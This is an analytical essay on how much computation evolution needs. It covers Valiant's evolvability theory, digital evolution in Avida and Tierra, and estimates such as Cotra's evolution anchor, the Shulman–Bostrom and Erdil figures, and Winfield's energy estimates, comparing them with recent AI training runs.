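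Conjunctions, which require all the variables in some subset to be true, are evolvable when every condition is equally likely. Mutations add, remove or swap a variable. Suppose the target is "variables 1, 2 and 3 are all true" and the organism always answers yes, which is wrong in 7/8 of conditions. Adding the irrelevant variable 4 cuts the error rate to 1/2, so selection favours the addition at first, and later mutations can remove it.

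Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. In Valiant's proof, the number of conditions used to test each mutant grows as the sixth power of n/ε, where n is the number of variables and ε is the permitted error. With 100 variables and an error of 0.1, this is around 10^19 conditions, but that is an upper limit, and the search may need far fewer.

Parity functions, by contrast, are not evolvable. A parity function checks whether an odd number of the variables in some subset are true, and the search has to find that subset. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all conditions, so a wrong guess scores exactly zero, even if its subset is off by only one variable. Other kinds of candidate face the same problem, because the squares of any candidate's scores against all 2^n parity functions add up to at most one. At most 10,000 of those functions can therefore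 give it a score 0.01 or more away from zero. With 100 variables there are 1.3 × 10^30 parity functions, so if selection can't detect differences smaller than 0.01, finding the right one takes on the order of 10^26 tests.

Parity functions are hard to evolve because selection depends only on total scores. A program with access to the individual examples can treat each one as a linear equation, and slightly more than 100 random examples are normally enough to identify the subset. Valiant's proof relies on a result by Michael Kearns about learners that use statistical queries, which return averages over many examples but never a single example. Kearns proved that no such learner can find parity functions efficiently, and Valiant showed that anything evolvable must be learnable in this way.

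Vitaly Feldman then showed, as *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains, that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn when it may only propose a candidate and ask how well it performs. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) describes how restrictive this is. Feldman also showed that linear separators, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, are not evolvable if evolution has to succeed however often each condition occurs.

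EQU belongs to this family because it returns 1 when an even number of its two inputs are 1. It is the complement of XOR, which computes the odd parity of two inputs. With two inputs, however, there are only four subsets, and partial credit would still work. AND matches EQU on three of the four input pairs, so it would score 0.5 in Valiant's model. The table shows how quickly this partial credit disappears as n grows, when AND and even parity both take n inputs.

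| Inputs | Possible subsets | Score of AND when the target is even parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^-30 |

The theorem doesn't explain why EQU failed to evolve when it was the only rewarded function, because Avida gave no partial credit and EQU is too small for the theorem to matter. The theorem does show that rewarding only total performance can be useless for larger functions of the same kind, even those with a short description. For example, a circuit for the parity of 100 known inputs needs fewer than 400 NAND gates, at four per XOR.

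It also covers only a single stage of evolution with one target. An experimenter who knew the right subset could reward the parity of its first variable, then of its first two, and so on. Each stage would involve trying at most 100 variables, so the search would take at most 10,000 tests instead of 10^26, but the rewards would reveal the answer one variable at a time. Valiant thinks biological evolution also proceeds in stages, a process he calls "evolvable target pursuit", with each target within reach because of the environment and what evolved before. He attributes that combination to luck, but in a computer someone has to supply it.

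### Peaks that take too long to climb

In his 2019 paper *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Artem Kaznatcheev challenges biologists' usual assumption that a population can quickly climb to the nearest fitness peak, even if higher ones exist elsewhere. He treats a fitness landscape as a computational problem and studies how the number of steps in the climb grows with the number of genes.

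A small example shows how a climb can be long on a landscape with a single peak. Take three genes with two variants each, and let fitness rise along this path:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

Every step changes one gene and raises fitness, but the path goes through all eight genotypes to reach a peak one mutation from the start. With 50 genes, the same pattern takes about 10^15 steps. A population that always took the largest available improvement would go straight from 000 to 100, so this landscape is hard only for a population that takes small improvements first.

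Kaznatcheev constructed fitness landscapes with a single peak on which populations that adopt one beneficial mutation at a time need exponentially many steps to reach the peak. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, there are also rugged landscapes on which no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak. These are worst cases, and he leaves open how common such landscapes are in nature.

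On such a landscape, more computation keeps increasing fitness because the population never runs out of improvements. Kaznatcheev connects this with long-running experiments on bacteria, in which fitness seems to keep rising, ever more slowly, without reaching a ceiling. But these improvements may not amount to new abilities. EQU needn't lie at a peak, so its evolution in Avida isn't evidence either way.

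### Why long runs stop producing anything new

These results all concern reaching a target that exists, but in longer runs of digital evolution, organisms may run out of targets. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing novel forms. Standish observed that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity at first and then "peter out", whereas life on Earth appears to have kept generating new forms for four billion years.

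His measurements of a Tierra run of six billion virtual instructions also show when new kinds of organism appeared. Genomes grew during the run, but complexity did not. He sorted the organisms into 26 types by how they interacted.

| Virtual instructions executed | New types | Median complexity (instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 402 million | 17 | 57 |
| 402 million to 2.4 billion | 0 | |
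| 2.4 billion to 6 billion | 9 | 36 |

Two thirds of the types appeared in the first 7% of the run, and the later ones were mostly simpler than the early ones. The most complex late type scored 44, compared with 70 for the ancestor. These results come from a single run, and Standish warned that complexity might build up in the unused parts of genomes over much longer periods.

Checking this in longer runs need not take much computation. Standish's full estimate took years of processor time, but counting the positions where mutations change behaviour took about three hours. The full estimate was never more than 58% higher than the count.

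Standish reports the usual explanation, that these systems quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Once a Tierran program in an environment that favours small size has shrunk to 22 instructions, little is left to remove. An Avida organism that performs all nine functions has earned every available reward and can improve further only by copying itself more efficiently. Running such a population ten times as long would use ten times the computation without producing a tenth function, except by accident. Past that point, there is no meaningful figure for the computation that additional complexity requires.

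Other systems show a similar slowdown. The organisms in *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* had to keep the concentrations of two substances steady, and randomly generated organisms almost always failed badly at this. Fitness rose rapidly, then slowed and reached a plateau, with most of the gain in the first several thousand generations. The researchers couldn't rule out slight growth after about 5,000 generations. Repeated runs never ended with identical organisms, so there must be many fitness peaks, and a population may have stopped on one well below the highest.

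*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* reports that when mutation rates can evolve on rugged landscapes, they typically fall to a low level because most mutations are harmful in the short run. Populations then adapt less well in the long run. Engineers whose algorithms adjusted their own mutation rates had the same problem with complex tasks. The 2003 Avida runs avoided it because the team fixed the rate.

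### Coevolution and changing environments

If organisms exhaust what a fixed environment offers, one remedy is to make the environment richer. Adami's group did this by adding computational tasks to Avida, and the organisms' complexity rose. Ray tried using the internet as an already complex environment in network Tierra, a version of Tierra. According to Standish, Ray's team had kept multicellular organisms from reverting to single cells but had not achieved growing complexity.

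Coevolution makes other organisms part of the environment, so each improvement in one creates a new problem for the rest. Zaman and colleagues' parasites had this effect in Avida, but they pushed hosts to evolve functions from a fixed list of nine. Kumar and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Core War is closer to being open-ended, because each new warrior had to beat its predecessors and no list of tasks limited what it could do.

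If every candidate in such an arms race has to face all earlier winners, a test in the hundredth round takes 100 times as many battles as a test in the first. Over 100 rounds, the total number of battles is about 50 times what it would be against one fixed opponent, and over 1,000 rounds it is about 500 times. Testing only against recent winners would avoid this growth, but warriors might lose the ability to beat older ones.

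Changing the environment over time is another way to keep selection working. In Valiant's model, a change of conditions can lower an organism's score, but the search for improvements continues from the current population, so the result of one phase can be the starting point for the next. Kashtan, Noor and Alon tested a version of this in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), with simulations that included circuits of NAND gates. Populations reached a goal in fewer generations when the goal kept changing, as long as the experimenters chose successive goals that shared some subproblems. The speed-up was larger for harder goals, so the number of generations needed grew more slowly with difficulty.

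Cicala and colleagues' 2026 experiment varied the environment across space by giving each grid of Z80 programs its own polynomial to compute. But the number of different polynomials was fixed in advance, so once programs had solved them all, the run could end the same way as Avida's. To keep going, the system would have to generate new tasks itself, each close enough to the last for blind mutation to get from one solution to the next.

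## Extrapolating from digital evolution to biological evolution

Nobody knows how the computation needed to evolve EQU scales up to that needed to evolve a brain. Most people who want to know how much computation evolving intelligence takes therefore estimate how much took place in animals before humans appeared, and treat that as roughly what a blind search needs.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. They give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiply by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add little to this total, since before farming fewer than 10^7 were alive at once, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

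Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running a billion times faster than life, which takes as much computation as simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The published estimate assumes that each neuron takes between 1 and about 10^10 FLOPS, depending on the level of detail, and gives a total of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. These inputs actually give 10^34 to 10^44 FLOPS, so the published low end looks a thousand times too low. A century of hardware progress at the assumed pace would add 15 orders of magnitude to the 10^16 FLOPS of the fastest machine of the time, which only just reaches the published low end.

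The better-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces her derivation of the evolution anchor:

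- The earliest nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds.
- The average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode (a tiny roundworm), or 10^4 FLOP per second.
- About 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment.

The product is 10^41 FLOP. Cotra chose nematodes because they do more computation in total than people do. Today's nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, while seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24, and for nearly all of the period there were no people.

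Shulman and Bostrom's range is a rate, so comparing it with Cotra's total means multiplying it by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year, which gives 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of that range mainly because she allows little computation per neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so her 10^4 FLOP per second is about 33 FLOP per second per neuron, compared with 1,000 in what Shulman and Bostrom call an extremely simple model.

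For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known AI training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure dates from September 2025 or earlier, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used it. Developers rarely publish such numbers, and newer runs may be larger. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* puts two 2026 models at about 10^27 FLOP.

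Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is about 2 × 10^14 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. Growth is unlikely to last that long, given the energy figures below.

### Counting sunlight

Another method avoids neurons altogether. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft written during a 2023 mentorship programme, describe a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year would pay for 10^47 erasures a year if the planet were as cold as deep space. Erdil then reduced this figure for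 four reasons:

- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times more energy than the limit.
- Only about one part in 100 to 1,000 of the energy goes into evolution.
- Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than deep space, and the limit rises with temperature.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought it more realistic to assume that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as a human body or a human brain. That gives 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both within a factor of five of Cotra's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their estimates and Cotra's both rely on an estimate of how many FLOP a human brain performs. Ahuja and Schmidt also concede that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's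 entire energy supply might not be enough to simulate the Earth.

The highest figure they collected comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who argued that evolution acts on molecules and that a true upper limit must include every atom. He assumed one FLOP per atom per second, which is probably far too little, and multiplied by a million to cover other species and their surroundings.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
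| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Solar energy, used as efficiently as a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Nematode-sized nervous systems | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | The neurons of all animals | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Erdil | Solar energy, at an adjusted physical limit | 10^45 |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

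### Winfield's estimate from robot controllers

*Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, by the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield, is unusual in starting from an experiment in artificial evolution. Winfield wanted to counter the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that once artificial evolution produced an AI, people could soon improve the process to produce something smarter. He uses a typical experiment that evolves a neural network to control a simple robot. The network has about 100 artificial neurons, roughly comparable to a nematode's 302. Evolving a population of 100 robots for 1,000 generations in simulation takes about 10 hours on a workstation and uses 9,000 kilojoules of electricity.

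Winfield's formula for the total energy is E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. Extrapolating requires knowing how e grows with the individual's complexity. Kleiber's law relates an animal's mass to the energy it uses, and Winfield proposed looking for a similar rule relating a network's size to the energy needed to test it. He had only one or two points at the bottom of the scale, too few to plot such a rule, so he scaled by the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A nematode has about 5,000 and a person has 10^14 to 10^15, so he estimated that testing a human-sized network would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as testing a nematode-sized one.

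In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, a blog post about the paper, Winfield (2014) puts the energy for simulating and testing one human-equivalent network at about 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule, EJ, is 10^18 joules). He multiplies this by a million, a factor he calls very optimistic, to cover population size, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs, which gives 100,000 EJ. People used about 539 EJ in 2010, so evolving a human-equivalent AI would take about 200 years of the world's energy use at that rate.

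The calculation seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying 9,000 kilojoules by 10^10 gives about 10^14 kilojoules, his figure, but all 100,000 tests in the robot experiment together used 9,000 kilojoules. A single test used 90 joules. If he arrived at the figure this way, he counted the population and the generations twice. Starting from 90 joules, with the same scale factors and the same million, the total is between 0.9 and 90 EJ, or between about 15 hours and two months of the world's energy use in 2010.

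Winfield's conclusion could still be right. He expected his scale factors to be too low, because more complex creatures need longer tests. If a robot's test covers a minute of simulated time and a mind's test covers a 15-year childhood, the difference in length alone adds a factor of about eight million. The total would then be at least 70 times his published figure. Depending on what counts as a test, the estimate ranges from an afternoon's electricity to thousands of years of it, so the 200-year figure deserves little weight.

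Small experiments already need longer tests. Winfield cites a 2014 study by Auerbach and Bongard that evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures for a single skill, crossing ridged, icy ground. The study took 100 years of processor time. At 3 billion cycles a second, that is about 10^19 cycles, at least 50,000 times as many as one EQU success took in Avida.

The FLOP and energy estimates can be compared using an assumed chip efficiency. The commenter who estimated the size of 2026's models assumed that chips drawing 300 megawatts perform about 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations per second, or 1.3 × 10^12 per joule. At that efficiency, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take about 140 million times the energy the world used in 2010, and Winfield's 100,000 EJ would be enough for about 10^35 FLOP.

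### Scaling up from EQU

Digital evolution allows a different extrapolation, which is worth doing mainly to see how it behaves. Each EQU success in the 2003 experiment took about 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions, and the evolved programs needed a median of 28 instructions to perform the function. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 DNA bases. Biologists disagree about how many are functional, but if a tenth are, the genome has 3 × 10^8 functional bases, about ten million times the number of instructions needed for EQU.

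The table shows the result if the computation grows as a fixed power of the number of parts. The third column uses the earlier estimate of 1,300 to 6,900 machine cycles per virtual instruction, and the last column gives FLOPs, assuming one per cycle.

| Power | Virtual instructions | Machine cycles | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 | About a millionth of Grok 4's training |
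| 2 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 | 7 to 36 times Grok 4's training |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 | About 100 million times Grok 4's training |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^42 | 4 to 20 times Cotra's evolution anchor |

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The rows differ by 21 orders of magnitude even though they all start from the same Avida measurement. That measurement is Avida's only contribution, and a hundredfold error in it would shift each row by only two orders of magnitude. One can make evolution look feasible by picking a power of 1 or 2, or hopeless by picking 4. A power of about 3.9 reproduces Cotra's figure almost exactly, but this isn't evidence for either number, because some power will match any target.

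Better data might in principle settle the power. To get the final answer right to within a factor of ten, researchers would have to know the power to within about 0.14. If they evolved a function ten times the size of EQU, that would mean measuring the ratio of the computation needed for the two functions to within about 40%. The 2003 experiment isn't that precise even for EQU. With 23 successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 60%, so the computation per success could be 44% higher or 23% lower than measured. Hundreds of runs on each function would fix this and take only a modest amount of computation.

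A harder problem is that the computation needed may not scale as a fixed power of function length. Evenly spaced functions would give a power of about 1, but if the gaps between them widen, the computation can grow exponentially, faster than any fixed power. Measurements on functions of 28 or 280 instructions can't show how wide the gaps are at 3 × 10^8 instructions.

An Avida instruction holds up to 4.7 bits, while a DNA base holds two. Counting bits instead of parts also lowers the figure in the bottom row about thirtyfold. Most of those bases also help build the liver, the skin and the rest of the body, and nobody knows how many would have to be correct to build the brain alone.

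### The world around the brains

Sempere accepts Cotra's arithmetic about neurons but thinks it omits a large amount of computation. Neurons respond to the world, so a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate the world as well, just as a computer training AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as the network. He doesn't say how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His example at the low end is the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS. At the high end is something like the Earth, and a supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOPS built to simulate the weather covers only the atmosphere.

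Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation simulating the environment would add. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a global model of the atmosphere takes about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with the 10^41 FLOP for the nervous systems. But one Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 worms. If each worm needed its own world at Minecraft's level of detail, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the nervous systems, bringing the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

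A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* thought that the worms probably don't matter much and that one graphics card for each human-sized creature would be enough. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10^14 FLOPS each come to half of what Cotra allows for the nervous systems, so the objection would add only 50% to her total. He also wouldn't be surprised if clever shortcuts reduced the computation needed for such a simulation by six orders of magnitude.

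Digital evolution gives Sempere some support. In Karl Sims's experiments with block creatures, most of the processor time went into simulating the physics, not into the networks that controlled the creatures. But an environment can also take almost no computation, as in Avida. Which kind of environment intelligence would need to evolve is a matter of opinion. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than one that imitates nature. They also dismiss evolving real robots to avoid the simulation, because robots learn in real time and the important steps could take millions of years.

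Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to quantify Sempere's objection and gave up. They found it hard even to say what the simplest adequate world would be. They also thought that replacing the Earth with the smallest world that might work would require guesswork, which the evolution anchor is attractive for avoiding because it records what evolution actually took. Jennifer Lin, whose review of Cotra's report they summarise, adds that a rerun would need two other things missing from the estimate, simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored.

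### Help that the experimenters gave

Several features of the experiments, especially the rewards and the programming language, could make any extrapolation from them too low. Scaling up the 2003 figure by any power therefore assumes that somebody supplies equally good intermediate rewards all the way from logic functions to human thought. The hand-written ancestor does not have this effect, at least in Avida, where a random search could have replaced it with little computation.

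Biological evolution had intermediate rewards without a designer, since a slightly better eye or memory is often useful. An experimenter who adds good rewards to a simulation may only be restoring what living things already had. The large reductions in compute that rewards produced in Avida show how much less efficient an artificial search is without them, so they can't simply be used to lower the evolution anchor's compute estimate.

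Testing a mind could also take far more computation than testing an Avida genotype, which ran for about 890 virtual instructions. A test of a human-like mind might include a childhood. At 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's figure for the human brain, 15 years come to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thousandth of Grok 4's training run, for a single candidate. Evolving EQU took about 27 million candidates per success. If evolving a mind took only as many, and every candidate needed a full childhood, the search would use about 10^31 FLOP, or 25,000 times Grok 4's training run. Most candidates in such a search would have much smaller brains, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that a good test could be far shorter than a lifetime, so this calculation is less a forecast than an illustration of why the number of candidates can't be converted into computation without knowing how much each test takes.

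### Computation that nature spent on other things

Other differences suggest that the biological totals are too high as a guide to what a search needs. Besides recurring lethal mutations and selection against costly brains, Shulman and Bostrom mention several things that an engineer could avoid:

- Evolution had to invent the chemistry that powers cells, and computers run on electricity.
- Populations get stuck at local optima that a person would notice and get around.
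- Natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

A language model that proposes mutations can exploit such similarities, but only after costly training.

The table applies the savings that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, without being able to choose between them, to three of the starting estimates.

| Starting estimate (FLOP) | 5 orders saved | 10 orders saved | 25 orders saved |
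| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^38 (their low end) | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 10^41 (Cotra) | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| 3 × 10^51 (their high end) | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |

Digital evolution experiments can at least rule out the lowest estimates in this table. At 3 × 10^13, evolving human intelligence would take about as much computation as evolving one EQU function, and 10^16 is only a few hundred times more. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is plausible only if the starting estimate is very high, and the result is then close to the amount of computation used to train Grok 4.

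Population size is another reason to think that biological totals overstate the computation needed. Cotra's figure grows in proportion to the number of animals alive, but the rate at which a species gains information from selection hardly depends on its population size. Most of the 10^21 worms alive at any moment had no effect on human ancestry. Large populations do have an advantage, because selection has little effect on mutations whose benefit is smaller than about one divided by the population size. In Avida's populations of 3,600, that threshold is about 0.03%. In a species with billions of members, selection can act on benefits a million times smaller, so the species may evolve through small improvements that would be effectively neutral in Avida.

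Winfield also estimated the energy that natural evolution used. His upper limit is all the energy that plants and algae have ever captured, about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. His lower limit is a rough count that includes only direct human ancestors. He split this ancestry into seven stages, from single cells to hominids, and multiplied the energy each animal used before reproducing by the number of generations and the size of the breeding population. He reports about 8,000 EJ, although the entries in his table multiply out to about 800 EJ. The limits are nine or ten orders of magnitude apart, depending on which lower figure is used.

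His hominid stage has 400,000 generations of 1,000 individuals, each living 15 years before reproducing. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, that comes to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Earlier stages had many more animals but much smaller brains, and probably raise the total by less than a factor of ten. By this estimate, human ancestors did about a hundred-millionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate.

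Whether that lower count is fair depends on how much the other animals contributed. Winfield calls it controversial to leave out insects and plants, which human ancestors depended on for food, and describes his population sizes as guesses. He thinks nobody can know how much of the Earth's life was necessary, because species continually shape one another's surroundings. The Avida experiment with parasites supports this view, because leaving out the parasites reduced computation but also kept EQU from evolving.

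### Best cases for the sceptic and the optimist

Winfield makes the most direct sceptical case. He argues that even if engineers found the right algorithm, they would have to sustain ecosystems of co-evolving artificial species for long enough to make progress, which would probably take many orders of magnitude more energy than his own extrapolation. A sceptic can add that Avida and Tierra stopped producing new abilities once they had used up what their environments offered. On this view, an engineer without a theory of intelligence wouldn't know which environments to build, so the complexity brake would apply to designing environments.

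The figures are also based on a history in which intelligence evolved. If intelligence is a rare accident, most reruns would fail and the expected amount of computation would be higher, by up to six orders of magnitude according to an estimate by Erdil that Ahuja and Schmidt report.

Optimists include the computer scientist Shane Legg, whose 2008 argument Shulman and Bostrom cite. Legg conceded that evolution's full computation was far out of reach, but he thought people could repeat its progress with much less, partly because the relevant history starts with nervous systems and partly because an engineer can use a smooth series of pure intelligence tests. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the weight of Cotra's anchor to 3%. In her own model, better algorithms could lower the requirement from 10^41 to about 10^36 by 2100.

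The most favourable estimates combine the ancestors-only count with the reductions in compute that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible. Starting from 10^33 FLOP, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^28, about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A reduction of 10 orders leaves 10^23, well below Grok 4's training compute. These estimates are weak because the count assumes that no other species mattered, and nobody has measured a reduction of either size against natural evolution. The two steps may also overlap, since the ancestors-only count already excludes most of the animals whose evolution had nothing to do with intelligence.

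As Shulman and Bostrom note, Baum argued that evolution before the first neurons had already organised the genome so that random changes often produce something useful. If so, every estimate that starts with the first neurons omits billions of years of evolution whose results a new search would have to reproduce or engineers would have to supply. Bryson and Ofria's tests lend his argument some support, since changes to Avida's language alone allowed many more functions to evolve.

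### How much weight forecasters gave the anchor

Cotra used evolution's total computation mainly as a soft upper limit on the computation needed to develop advanced AI, not as a likely estimate, because developers in 2020 had methods other than blind search. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she gave this evolution anchor a 10% weight and most of the remaining weight to estimates based on the computation of a single human brain.

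Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, reports that Cotra's central forecast of around 2050 now looks much too late. It attributes most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 200%. Her result barely changes if all the anchors, including the extreme ones, are removed except the one based on a human brain planning over hours to days.

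The models that overtook her forecast learned by gradient training, so this history can't show whether 10^41 was too high or too low for evolution. Nobody has tried to evolve a comparable system from scratch by mutation and selection. The nearest attempt so far is the small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained without gradients.
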